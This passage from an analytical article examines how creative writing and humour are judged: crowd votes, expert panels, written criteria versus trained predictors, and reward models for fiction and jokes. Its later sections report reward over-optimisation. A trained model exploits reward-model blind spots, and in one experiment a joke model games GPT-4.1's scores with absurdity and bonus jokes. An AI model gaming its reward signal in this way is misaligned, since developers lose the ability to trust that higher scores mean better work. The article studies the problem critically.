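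These rules deal with luck and with switches like the one with Llama 4, but companies can still choose the version that suits voters best. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with these companies, because it sells evaluations to AI developers.

### A humour leaderboard

Arena counts jokes as creative writing, so its ranking cannot show whether a model is better at comedy than at ghost stories. *Are We Benchmarking the Wrong Thing?*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, announced a smaller project that ranks models by how well they match people's preferences in humour. The project appears to give each model a question with several answers and check whether it picks the one that people voted funniest. If so, a high score would show that a model predicts votes well, but not whether it writes good jokes.

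A reply on the forum lists what readers would need to know to interpret the scores, including where the answers came from, what voters were asked and whether the order of the answers varied. Without those details, the ranking is weak evidence about any model's sense of humour.

The same reply describes research on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players choose the funniest card to complete a phrase. Across 9,894 rounds, five leading models matched the human choice more often than chance, but they agreed with one another more than with people, partly because they shared a preference for cards in certain positions. In other research, a program trained on 300,000 online games predicted winners partly from players' taste for short, crude punchlines. A model could do well on a humour leaderboard by favouring the same kind of punchline.

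### Poems and prose

"Expert" in Arena's Expert ranking refers to the difficulty of the prompts, not the qualifications of the voters. Researchers therefore have to ask trained readers directly to find out whether they would vote differently.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to judge poems by famous poets alongside imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The title of their 2024 paper gives the result: *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Readers gave a poem lower ratings when they believed it was by an AI. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence.

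ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, but we can still learn something about the readers from the result. A short, clear poem has an advantage when someone reads it once for a survey. A reader who returns to a difficult poem, or studies it with a teacher, may get more from it than the survey can measure. For readers who would never return to it, the first impression is what matters.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked leading AI models and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes to imitate the styles of award-winning authors in short passages. Expert and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for closeness to the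 author's style. Lay readers had no such clear preference.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality, and lay readers' preferences also shifted towards them. The researchers attribute much of the change to fine-tuning having removed habits that marked the earlier passages as AI writing, such as frequent clichés.

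The reversal makes it unlikely that the experts were simply prejudiced against machines. They seem to have objected to particular features of the prose that bothered lay readers less, and they changed their verdict when those features disappeared. But imitating an established author in a short passage does not test whether a model can sustain a plot over a novel or develop its own style.

### Joke writers and live audiences

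Toplyn and Amir argue in *JEST* that professional joke writers judge jokes more reliably than non-experts do. They based a test of joke-rating systems on the judgement of seven television joke writers, who have more than 120 years of professional experience between them. The writers rated 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). One text is about pyjamas that look like office wear, so that you can get fired and go straight back to bed without changing.

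The experts often disagreed. All seven gave the same rating to only 20% of the texts, and average ratings ranged from 0.35 for the strictest expert to 1.74 for the most generous. They agreed more about which texts were funnier, with an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs of experts. That is far above the correlation of about 0.12 implied for the students who rated poems in Kaufman and Baer's research. However, the comparison overstates how well the joke writers agreed about humour, because about a quarter of the texts they rated were ordinary remarks that ChatGPT had written not to be jokes, and most people can tell a remark from a joke.

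Toplyn and Amir based the final scores on only the three experts who had spread their ratings most evenly over the scale. These experts were also relatively generous, and the share of texts that counted as very funny rose from 18% to 35%, although the order of the texts hardly changed. The scores are therefore some evidence of which jokes these experts thought were better, but much weaker evidence that a particular joke is "very funny".

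Toplyn and Amir asked seven professional joke writers to predict how funny typical American adults would find each text, not how funny they found it themselves. They chose professionals because such writers have spent years hearing studio audiences react to their jokes. No ordinary people rated the texts. Toplyn and Amir cite earlier research that non-experts judge creative work poorly, and leave testing this on their own texts to future work. The study therefore does not show that the joke writers predict the public's reaction better than the same number of ordinary people would.

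Several AI models agreed fairly well with the three experts. In March 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 0.29. Some of this agreement may again come from telling jokes apart from remarks. Witscript, a joke-writing program, wrote the funny replies and ChatGPT wrote the unfunny ones, so a model could also have told them apart by style.

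Toplyn and Amir consider live audience laughter a better measure than ratings, but it was impractical for 80 texts. They had used it earlier in a much smaller test of Witscript, which Toplyn developed. A professional writer for a late-night television show wrote jokes on eight news topics, and Toplyn used Witscript to generate jokes on the same topics. Each chose the best jokes from their own batch. The comedian Mike Perkins then performed the chosen jokes in two sets in North Hollywood, to audiences of 35 and 15. He did not know which ones the AI had generated.

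Each set had four AI jokes and four human jokes. The researchers measured the volume and duration of the laughter after each joke and combined them into one score. In the first set, the AI jokes averaged 106 and the human jokes 104. In the second, the AI jokes averaged 66 and the human jokes 99. The AI wrote the joke that got the most laughter.

Toplyn and Amir concluded that the AI jokes got as much laughter as the professional's, but eight jokes from each source are too few to establish that. Over both sets, the professional's jokes got about 18% more laughter. Individual jokes varied so much that the margin of error on this difference is nearly as large as the average laughter per joke. The results are consistent with the professional being much funnier than Witscript or somewhat less funny. They better support a weaker claim, that Witscript can produce some jokes that make a live audience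 laugh.

A professional comedy writer also chose which of the AI's jokes the audience heard, so the test measured the writer's judgement as well as the program. The audience never heard the rejected jokes, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed to the success.

### Experts or the intended audience

The best argument for relying on experts is that they notice differences that lay readers miss but may still benefit from. An editor who cuts a cliché improves a story even for readers who couldn't name the problem. The former *New Yorker* editor who almost always rejected Claude's captions objected to their phrasing.

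Experts have also read more, so they recognise familiar devices more quickly. Someone who asks Arena for one story may enjoy its ending, while an editor who has read fifty stories by the same model may predict it. Voters who see only a single pair of stories cannot penalise a model for writing much the same story for everyone. Lay readers might come to share the editor's objection after reading enough of the stories.

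Most stories and jokes are for people without professional training, and experts can misjudge what those people enjoy. A comedian whose joke gets a laugh has succeeded with that audience, whatever other comedians think. Experts also bring the tastes of their profession, as literary prize juries do when they choose books that many later readers rate lower. If lay readers read a simple poem and a difficult one with care and prefer the simple one, an expert's preference for the difficult one does not show that the lay readers are mistaken.

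Which readers' judgement to use depends on the purpose. A company that wants a chatbot to write birthday limericks can learn a lot from Arena's visitors, who ask for this kind of writing and judge the results. A literary magazine would learn more from its own editors and subscribers who read whole stories. Arena's ranking is a weaker guide for the magazine because it mixes limericks with fiction and meme explanations, and because its voters may never have read the magazine.

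## What votes capture that written criteria miss

People often agree that a story is good but can't explain why, so a written list of criteria may leave out some of what they respond to. But a reader who enjoys a story's rhythm can upvote it without noticing that rhythm was the reason. Vote totals may therefore reflect preferences that many people share but can't fully put into words. If they do, that is a good reason to use votes despite the effects of timing, position and herding.

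Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of what people reward is tacit in this sense. Their preprint covers 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Of its 317 million judgements, about 219 million are reactions to news organisations' tweets, so the fiction and humour tasks are much smaller than the total suggests. For each task, the researchers measured how well written criteria predict which texts people rewarded, and how much better a model predicts this when trained directly on the texts and judgements.

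### Three ways to predict a vote

The main fiction task uses 96,080 stories from r/WritingPrompts. Half of them scored at least 10 and half scored less. The researchers balanced the two halves for length and built three predictors of which half a story belongs to:

- Programs compute something from the text. One program for plot looks at the story's length, its paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" become more common after the opening third. It can't tell whether one event causes another.
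- Written criteria go to an LLM judge, which applies them to the story one at a time. One criterion asks whether reading the story aloud would expose stumbles or awkward rhythm. The judge answers 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable". Another model then learns from the votes how much weight to give each answer, along with the results of the programs.
- The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the stories and their labels. Nobody tells it what to look for.

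The researchers compare the predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring story above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. On 7,008 stories not used to train the full model, the programs alone reached 0.612, the programs and criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792.

The full model did better than the judge even though it received less of the long stories. It received only about the first 4,000 characters, while the judge received the first 3,600 and the last 2,400, so only the judge had access to a twist at the end of a long story.

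### Searching for missing criteria

A poor list of criteria probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.665 and 0.792. The researchers drew on more than 53,000 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They also gave language models stories misjudged using the current list and had them suggest missing criteria, over several rounds. The AUC was 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668.

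They also estimated the value of criteria that nobody had proposed yet, using a method from ecology called capture–recapture. If most of the fish in a biologist's latest net belong to species she has already caught, the lake probably holds few others. If most belong to new species, many are probably still missing. Here, the criteria are the species and each round of proposals is a net. The researchers' upper limit on the missing value is:

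$$\text{missing value}\le G\times\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

$G$ is the AUC that the search has added so far, and $\mu$ is the share of the latest proposals that were new. For stories, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the limit is $0.015\times 0.367/0.633$, or about 0.009. Adding this to 0.665 gives 0.674, far below the full model's 0.792.

The calculation assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To check this, the researchers stopped seven of their searches at earlier rounds, calculated the limit at that point, and compared it with what later rounds added. According to a footnote, the limit held at all 30 points they tested, but in the appendix table it held at 18. Most of the failures came early in a search. For stories, the limit held from the fourth round on.

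A second check casts more doubt on the supposed limit of 0.674. The researchers ran three other published methods of finding criteria on the same stories, and one of them, ExperiGen, reached an AUC of 0.689 by itself. When they pooled the criteria from all three with their own, the AUC rose to 0.703, well above that limit. The formula can estimate what more rounds of the same search would find, but it is a poor guide to criteria that this search tends to miss.

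### Removing misleading cues

The gap could also be too large because the full model had learned cues that predict the label but are unrelated to quality. An early version of another task contained such a cue. Each year a guest editor picks the Wigleaf Top 50, a list of very short stories, from a longlist. The researchers had downloaded most of the winning stories from live websites and the rest of the longlist from an internet archive, so the source of the page alone predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. After they downloaded every story from the archive, the AUC of a simple predictor based on word counts fell from 0.799 to 0.541, barely better than guessing.

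The Reddit stories had a similar problem. Many of the low-scoring "stories" were moderators' removal notices, and the researchers deleted 1,957 of them.

To find less obvious cues, they used three kinds of test:

1. They checked whether a predictor relied on information from outside the story. For example, if it still works after someone scrambles the words, it can't be responding to the plot.
2. They checked whether a feature still predicts votes when they hold a related one constant. Stories in the first person might do well only because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more votes.
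3. They asked a language model whether each feature reflected the quality of the work or the circumstances in which people posted and selected it.

As a trial, researchers planted cues in the jokes, including a footnote mark that they added to 55% of the high-scoring jokes and 15% of the low-scoring ones. Their tests detected every cue.

The researchers then deleted the cues from the texts, compared texts that shared the same cue, or subtracted the part of a predictor's score that the cues could explain. On the story task, correcting for up to 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74. They estimate that it would fall to 0.73 if they could find and remove all such cues.

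### How much of the story vote can criteria explain?

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the researchers count only the part above 0.5 as shared preference. The share that the criteria explain is:

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}=\frac{0.165}{0.292}\approx 57\%$$

With the full model's estimated floor of 0.73, the share becomes $0.165/0.23$, or about 72%. The pooled criteria raise it further, as the table shows.

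| Criteria | Full model as measured (0.792) | Full model's estimated floor (0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own (0.665) | 57% | 72% |
| Pooled from all methods (0.703) | 70% | 88% |

Spangher and colleagues rely on the 57% figure, which they give in a footnote. In the main text, they put the unexplained part of story votes at 34–43%, and the upper end of that range matches the 57% figure. The floor of 0.73 would leave only 28% unexplained, which is below that range. Their analysis therefore supports answers from 57% to 88%, and they chose the one that leaves the most room for tacit preference.

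However, the figures based on the floor may be too high. They compare a corrected score for the full model with an uncorrected score for the criteria, which some of the same cues may also have raised. The correction may also remove real preferences. If readers enjoy first-person horror, correcting for genre and narration removes part of what they like.

### Jokes, moderators and editors

The criteria explain about 85% of the shared preference in upvotes on r/Jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. According to an appendix, they scored only jokes of at least 200 characters, which leaves out most one-liners. Only 48,802 of the 383,786 jokes in their data were that long, so the 85% figure may not hold for a typical joke on the forum.

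Some of the successful criteria also don't explain much. One of the two best is how likely people are to share the joke, which reached an AUC of 0.613 alone. Judging this is close to predicting the votes, and a judge that does it well may be using knowledge that nobody has written down. The researchers acknowledge that what counts as explainable depends on the judge. The other top criterion, whether the joke sets up one reading and then reveals another, does describe how a joke works. It reached 0.607.

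On the same forum, moderators' decisions to remove jokes are even easier to explain. The written criteria reached an AUC of 0.904 and the full model 0.923, so the criteria account for about 96% of the full model's improvement over chance (0.5). This makes sense because moderators enforce written rules.

The researchers found no gap for expert-curated lists of the best stories, which appear to be the Wigleaf Top 50. But the task is a poor test of whether a guest editor's taste is easier to put into words than that of Reddit voters. An expert had already chosen every story on the longlist, so the winners and losers were probably close in quality. The full model also had only 1,246 stories to learn from, compared with tens of thousands from Reddit. If neither predictor can learn much about the editor's taste, there will be no gap between them, even if that taste is hard to put into words.

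One task compared 36 *Saturday Night Live* sketches that aired with 36 that the producers cut after the dress rehearsal. The programs and criteria did no better than chance at telling them apart. The producers had watched the performances, and the scripts alone apparently did not contain what mattered.

Spangher and colleagues argue that low predictability does not explain their results in general. Across tasks, the relative size of the gap had almost no correlation (0.09) with how predictable the judgements were, and eleven tasks with similar predictability had gaps ranging from 0% to 44%. They report in one place that the gap does not change with the amount of training data, but in another that it grows.

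Another task used jokes that people posted under a hashtag for a game run by the television show *@midnight*. A single group of professional comedy judges, the show's staff, picked the best. The full model reached 0.732. The most that criteria could achieve is 0.804 in one table, which would leave no gap, and 0.579 in another, which would leave a large one. The test included only 80 winning jokes from eight games, too few to settle whether the staff's taste is easy to put into words.

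### Larger crowds and larger gaps

Across all seven fields, criteria explained expert curation best and community votes worst. The order was the same within academic papers, though the differences were small. The criteria explained 64% of the shared preference behind paper prizes, 61% behind acceptance decisions and 58% behind citations, which the researchers count as votes by other academics.

The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. With so few tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

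The researchers connect this with the work of Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies tacit knowledge. Collins argues that groups develop shared norms that change too often for anyone to write them down, and that people learn them by taking part. For example, a regular on r/WritingPrompts may know which kinds of twist have become stale, although no guide to the forum mentions them.

Platform effects could produce the same correlation. An editor who picks from a longlist can read every story, whereas thousands of voters see only the stories the site shows them. Exposure and earlier votes therefore also matter more in tasks with more judges. r/Jokes is an exception to the trend, with a very large crowd but a fairly small gap.

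### Picking the winner

A predictor with a higher AUC across thousands of stories will not necessarily pick better stories from a small group. The researchers tested this with prompts that had both high-scoring and low-scoring stories. For each prompt, they checked whether the criteria's top-ranked story was a high-scoring one, and whether the full model's was.

The full model's picks were right 6.1 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points. When the two picked different stories and only one was a winner, the full model had picked the winner about 60% of the time. The full model also did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could run this test.

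This is better evidence than the overall AUC because all the stories in a group answer the same prompt, so a predictor can't gain by recognising prompts that attract large crowds, as it can in the overall comparison.

The researchers also tested the predictors on AI-written stories. They had three language models write 18 stories for each prompt, using instructions that ranged from "write like a human" to a request for polished literary prose, and added the stories people had written for it. The criteria and the full model were each used to rank all the stories for each prompt. On average, the full model's top-ranked story came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking.

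Spangher and colleagues interpret this as a form of Goodhart's law. In their view, a story that the full model scores highly will usually also meet the written criteria, but choosing stories by the criteria alone loses qualities the criteria don't cover.

Across 7,236 AI-written stories, the criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first, out of 22 stories, a scene between a master and an apprentice that is half dialogue. It got full marks for rising action and payoff and none for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice and none for rising action or payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth.

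Many editors would probably prefer the second set of qualities, but no one voted on these stories or compared them, so the test can't show which of the conflicting predictions is right. A model trained on Reddit votes may also be unreliable on AI-written text, as the LitBench reward model was.

### Shared taste or traces of the platform

The researchers trained the full model to predict votes, so any accuracy it gains over the criteria comes from voting patterns that the criteria don't explain. Those patterns could reflect shared taste or something about Reddit that the researchers failed to correct for.

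Pure luck can't explain the gap between the two predictors. If a good story gets 3 votes because it was posted a minute after a popular one, neither predictor can predict that from the text, so the AUC of both falls and no gap opens between them. A platform effect can widen the gap only if it leaves a trace in the text that the full model can use and the criteria don't cover.

There are several possible traces:

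- The prompt is part of the full model's input, and stories under popular prompts get more votes. The researchers kept each prompt in either the training data or the test data, so the model could not memorise how individual prompts did. It could still learn which kinds of prompt draw a crowd.
- Writers of popular stories often add a note below the text, perhaps to thank readers. The researchers found edit notes in 1,439 high-scoring stories and 866 low-scoring ones and did not remove them. On their own, these notes would give an AUC of only about 0.506, so they matter little.
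- Some writers have followers and a recognisable style. The data does not identify the authors, so the researchers could not check this.

The labels make such traces more important. A story counts as low-scoring if it got fewer than 10 points, even if hardly anyone saw it. The higher-scoring story also did not have to be the later one. Much of the task may therefore be predicting whether a story got noticed.

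Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap between the criteria and the full model. They estimate that better wording of the criteria would add at most 0.05 to the AUC on any task, and an ideal judge at most 0.031. With both gains in full, the criteria would reach about 0.746 on the stories, which is below the full model's measured 0.792 but above its estimated floor of 0.73. Combining the criteria in other ways made no difference, nor did using separate criteria for different kinds of story. They also tested timing and exposure, and conclude that these don't account for the gap.

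In another check, the researchers took the part of the full model's score that the criteria could not reproduce and added it to the criteria, which raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773. The leftover part is therefore not random noise. But the test can't show whether it reflects taste or traces of the platform, because either could help predict the same kind of votes.

Two human annotators read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not, and described what these had in common compared with texts where the gap was small. They most often mentioned clear writing, twists and novelty. Readers plausibly enjoy these qualities, which supports the idea that the full model learned something about taste. But the annotators could name them, so they aren't entirely tacit. Part of the gap may exist because a language model can't recognise a good twist when asked to look for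 one. All the criteria scores came from language models, and no expert in fiction wrote a rubric for the study.

In their conclusions, the researchers call the difference a gap and say they have not shown it to be tacit knowledge. The test that compares stories written for the same prompt is the best evidence that votes contain preferences the criteria miss, because it removes the effect of popular prompts. Ruling out other explanations for the gap would require showing independent readers the two predictors' picks, with the votes hidden, and asking which is better.

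### When the judges have a rubric

In *Beyond Correctness*, the reward models that wrote out their reasons before judging did best on the paper's test set, WritingPreferenceBench. This seems to be the opposite of what might be expected if some preferences are hard to put into words. But the 81.8% accuracy mentioned earlier came from one model on the English pairs, and the other two models of this type were much less accurate.

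| Reward model that reasons first | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 based on Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1 based on DeepSeek-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 based on DeepSeek-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 56.8% | 50.3% |

These six figures average about 65%, compared with 52.7% for models that output a single score. The 52.7% is also uncertain, because the results table lists identical English figures for two unrelated single-score models in seven of eight genres, probably by mistake.

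Reasoning did not help the LLM judges, which had no training on preferences. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, was right on 48.1% of the English pairs, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which does not reason first, was right on 68.7%. One reward model may therefore have succeeded more because of its training or base model than because of its reasoning.

The labels also favour reasoning more than votes do, because annotators scored the texts with a written rubric. Eleven annotators trained for eight hours, discussed their disagreements over 50 practice texts, and scored each text from 0 to 3. A 3 means the text is original, stylistically fluent and good enough to publish, and a 2 means it is competent but predictable. The rubric also has detailed standards for each genre, such as whether a story shows events through action and dialogue. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators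 agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

The WritingPreferenceBench annotators had learned to judge by stated criteria, so a model that writes out reasons about originality and structure does much the same task. Reddit voters had no rubric, and LitBench models that reasoned first were worse at predicting their votes than models that gave only a verdict. This is consistent with the idea that votes reflect more unstated preference, but it is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and texts. The WritingPreferenceBench texts are all AI-written and include product manuals and meeting minutes as well as fiction.

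Annotators may also have favoured longer texts. *Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for some of the difference. The paper does not report how often the longer text won, so it is unclear how well a model could do by always choosing the longer one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and repeats that they are matched for length.

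## Training models to score well with the crowd

A reward model that ranks existing stories fairly well can still fail as a training target, because a model learning to write produces new kinds of text. If the reward model overrates some odd kind of story that people almost never write, its accuracy on Reddit stories will hardly suffer. But the writing model may happen to produce a story of that kind, and because training reinforces whatever scores well, it may end up producing them every time.

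### Picking the best of n

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n texts and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose a model writes four stories whose true quality is 6, 5, 7 and 4. The reward model's errors on them are +3, 0, −1 and +1, so it scores them 9, 5, 6 and 5. It picks the first story, which is above average but not the best, and overrates it by 3 points. Winning scores are usually too high, because a story is more likely to win if the reward model overrates it.

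If quality and error both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring story out of 16 scores 2.5 on average, half from quality and half from error. Picking from more candidates still gives better stories, but quality rises only half as fast as the score.

The result changes if the reward model overrates some bad stories. Suppose it has learned that twists are popular, and 1% of stories have so many twists that they make no sense. The reward model scores each of these stories 10, although their quality is −2.

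| Candidates | Quality of the pick without the blind spot | Score of the pick with the blind spot | Quality of the pick with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 9.5 | −1.7 |

With 16 candidates, the reward model is still useful. With 256, there is a 92% chance that at least one story has the nonsensical twists, and the reward model picks such a story. Over-optimisation is this pattern in the table, where the score keeps rising while quality rises and then falls. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because only about 2% of random pairs would include one of these stories.

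### From picking to training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes texts, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring texts more likely. After many rounds, a high-scoring kind of story can go from one in 100 outputs to most of them. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which slows this shift.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the writing model on existing preference pairs, making the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It never has to score a new text, so there is no separate reward model whose errors the writing model could exploit.

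Zhang and colleagues tried these methods on the caption-contest ratings. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate human captions, and then applied RLHF or DPO. Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons.

GPT-4 models judged the generated captions against ten human captions from the middle of the crowd's ranking. GPT-4 Turbo chose the funnier set of ten, while GPT-4o picked the best caption from each set and compared those two. The last column shows how much a model's captions for the same cartoon differ in meaning, and human captions score about 0.75.

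| Version of Mistral 7B | Wins, whole set | Wins, best caption | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 12.6% | 0.53 |
| Original with best-of-n | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.3% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| RLHF | 24.7% | 13.2% | 0.60 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 0.71 |

Best-of-n and RLHF used the same reward model. Using it to pick captions seemed to help, at least for whole sets, but training on it produced a model no better than the original. With 91 cartoons, the margins of error are close to ten points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

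An appendix reports that as RLHF raised the average reward from 0.006 to 0.259, the win rate peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 5.0%. That drop is too large to be chance. The peak matches the RLHF figure in the table, which suggests that the table shows RLHF's best result.

Zhang and colleagues think the reward model could rank sensible captions but gave misleading scores once training produced captions unlike those. Even a slight difference can matter, because small changes in wording can ruin a joke. The researchers suggest that DPO did better because it learned only from existing captions.

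Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge only Claude's captions, not those from the trained models, and people judged them much less favourably than GPT-4 Turbo did. The win rates are therefore probably too high. Comparisons between the methods are more reliable because the same judges assessed all five versions, but one method could still have learned a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

### The funniest joke according to GPT-4.1

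An informal experiment from 2025 illustrates what over-optimised jokes can look like. The experimenter had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, write jokes and GPT-4.1 score them. Each round of training made Qwen3-8B more likely to produce the jokes that scored above their group's average.

At first, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The experimenter then rewarded originality as well. Qwen turned to absurdity and began adding bonus jokes at the end, which raised its scores. In a third version, GPT-4.1 rated only humour but took originality into account. Scores rose again, and jokes about the devil scamming people scored well.

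After training restarted from an earlier point, the final winner began with a cat and a laser pointer, then moved on to wizardry, a portal to a realm of snacks, mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message. GPT-4.1 judged it far funnier than the experimenter did.

The experiment used a language model as the proxy instead of a crowd, so it isn't direct evidence about votes. It also can't show how much the jokes got worse, because no panel of people rated jokes from before and after training. But a reward model trained on votes is also a language model with blind spots, and training could exploit them in the same way.

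The developer of *jokegen2 1t rl*, another joke-writing model, tried to prevent one such trick. Another small language model scored the jokes using rules that penalise signs of laughter in the joke, because otherwise the model being trained would learn to add something like "lmao" to everything. Rules like this only help with tricks the developer has thought of.

### StoryReward and its picks

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryReward, a reward model for fiction trained on about 100,000 preference pairs. Its data include human stories from r/WritingPrompts and Douban, a Chinese website, but only about 6,000 of the pairs use a community score. Each of those pairs has two Douban stories from the same genre or the same author's column, and GPT-4o wrote a premise to fit both. The introduction calls the scores upvotes, but according to the method section, the preferred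 story was the one with more readers, so even these labels measure popularity rather than how much readers liked the stories.

About 30,000 other pairs contain a human story and a version that a language model deliberately made worse, for example by spoiling the ending. Another 10,000 contain two AI-written continuations of a human story, only one of which drew on the real continuation. In the rest, language models wrote both stories, and in many, another model judged which was better.

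The community scores seem to have contributed little. On the researchers' own test, which asks a judge to pick the best of four stories, the better version of StoryReward was right 75.0% of the time and GPT-4o 66.3%. Language models proposed many of the test's right answers, and people checked them. When the researchers replaced the Douban pairs with AI-written ones, they reported a drop from 75.0% to 73.9%, but the separate results for each type of question after the replacement average 75.0%, which would mean no drop.

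In a best-of-16 test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two human annotators ranked the stories, and a third settled disagreements. Xia and colleagues compared StoryReward's picks with those of five general-purpose reward models. Against each of the five, the better version of StoryReward chose the higher-ranked story in 68% to 75% of cases and the lower-ranked one in 14% to 26%. In the remaining cases, both models chose the same story.

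This is good evidence that a specialised reward model can choose among AI-written stories. The result is better than that of Fein and colleagues' human study, although the two tests are hard to compare. If the rival models picked no better than chance, StoryReward's picks would rank about fourth or fifth out of 16 on average. The rivals probably did somewhat better than chance, so StoryReward's picks may have ranked higher.

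The test covers only selection from 16 candidates, where over-optimisation has little room to appear. Xia and colleagues did not train a writing model on StoryReward, and their paper contains two signs of what might go wrong:

- An early version learned from pairs that set human-written text directly against AI-written text. It picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers suspect that it had learned surface differences between human and AI prose.
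- The better final version chose stories with more extreme variation in sentence length than the stories that were actually best. A writing model trained on it might learn to mix very short sentences with very long ones, whatever the story needed.

### Rewarding variety

A reward model that scores one text at a time can't penalise a writing model for giving everyone much the same story, and neither can a voter who sees only one pair. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research in which models did worse at creative writing after they were trained to be better assistants. It also cites a finding that RLHF makes output less varied than supervised fine-tuning does. The caption models did not follow this pattern, perhaps because they learned from many different human captions for each cartoon.

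Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, tried to keep this variety when training models on r/WritingPrompts stories. They measured each story's deviation, or how much it differs from the other stories for the same prompt. Their versions of DPO and a related method give more weight to good stories that are unusual, according to VentureBeat's *Midjourneys surprise new research on making LLMs write more creatively*. Suppose three good stories about a new king are similar, with a deviation of 0.2 each, and a fourth has a deviation of 0.8. If the weight is proportional to deviation, the fourth story counts four times as much as each of the others.

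Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*. A much smaller model trained by Chung and colleagues wrote about bear princes and set other stories underwater. Its training method made texts 23% more diverse but lowered quality by 5% on a score based on Reddit's preferences.

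That quality score and the training data were both based on Reddit, so a model that had learned to exploit a quirk of Reddit votes might have scored higher for doing so. The Decoder reports that human testers supported the findings, which is stronger evidence than the score because people read the stories.

The same problem affects *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), which reports stories 74.6% more diverse than those from ordinary DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. Quality was measured with ArmoRM, a reward model that was also used to choose the DPO model's training pairs. In the best-of-16 test, people ranked the better StoryReward model's pick above ArmoRM's 69% of the time.

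Diversity is also a proxy, and a model can raise it by writing nonsense. To prevent this, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward diversity only in stories that pass a quality threshold, $\tau$:

$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}Q & \text{if } Q<\tau\\ Q+D & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is quality and $D$ is diversity. Suppose the threshold is 1. An unusual story that breaks off before the end has a quality of 0.67 and a diversity of 0.9, while a complete but conventional story has a quality of 1 and a diversity of 0.2. Adding the two numbers would put the unfinished story ahead, 1.57 to 1.2. With the threshold, the unfinished story scores only 0.67 and ranks below the complete one.

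$D$ depends on how much a story differs from the others in genre, style, tone and names. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos limit how much extra names count, so that the model can't raise its score by filling a story with them. Their method increased diversity by more than 9% on average compared with alternatives.

Reddit scores were used only to filter the data, and a language model supplied much of the reward. The quality part of the reward checks basic requirements, such as whether a story is complete and follows the prompt, so a dull story can pass. People agreed with the language model's labels for categories such as genre and tone about 90% of the time, but that doesn't test whether it can recognise good writing.

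*Creative Priming* (2026) describes another option, multiplying quality by diversity, so that a worthless story scores zero however unusual it is. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also train for both at once in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2026), using a measure that favours groups of texts with different meanings.

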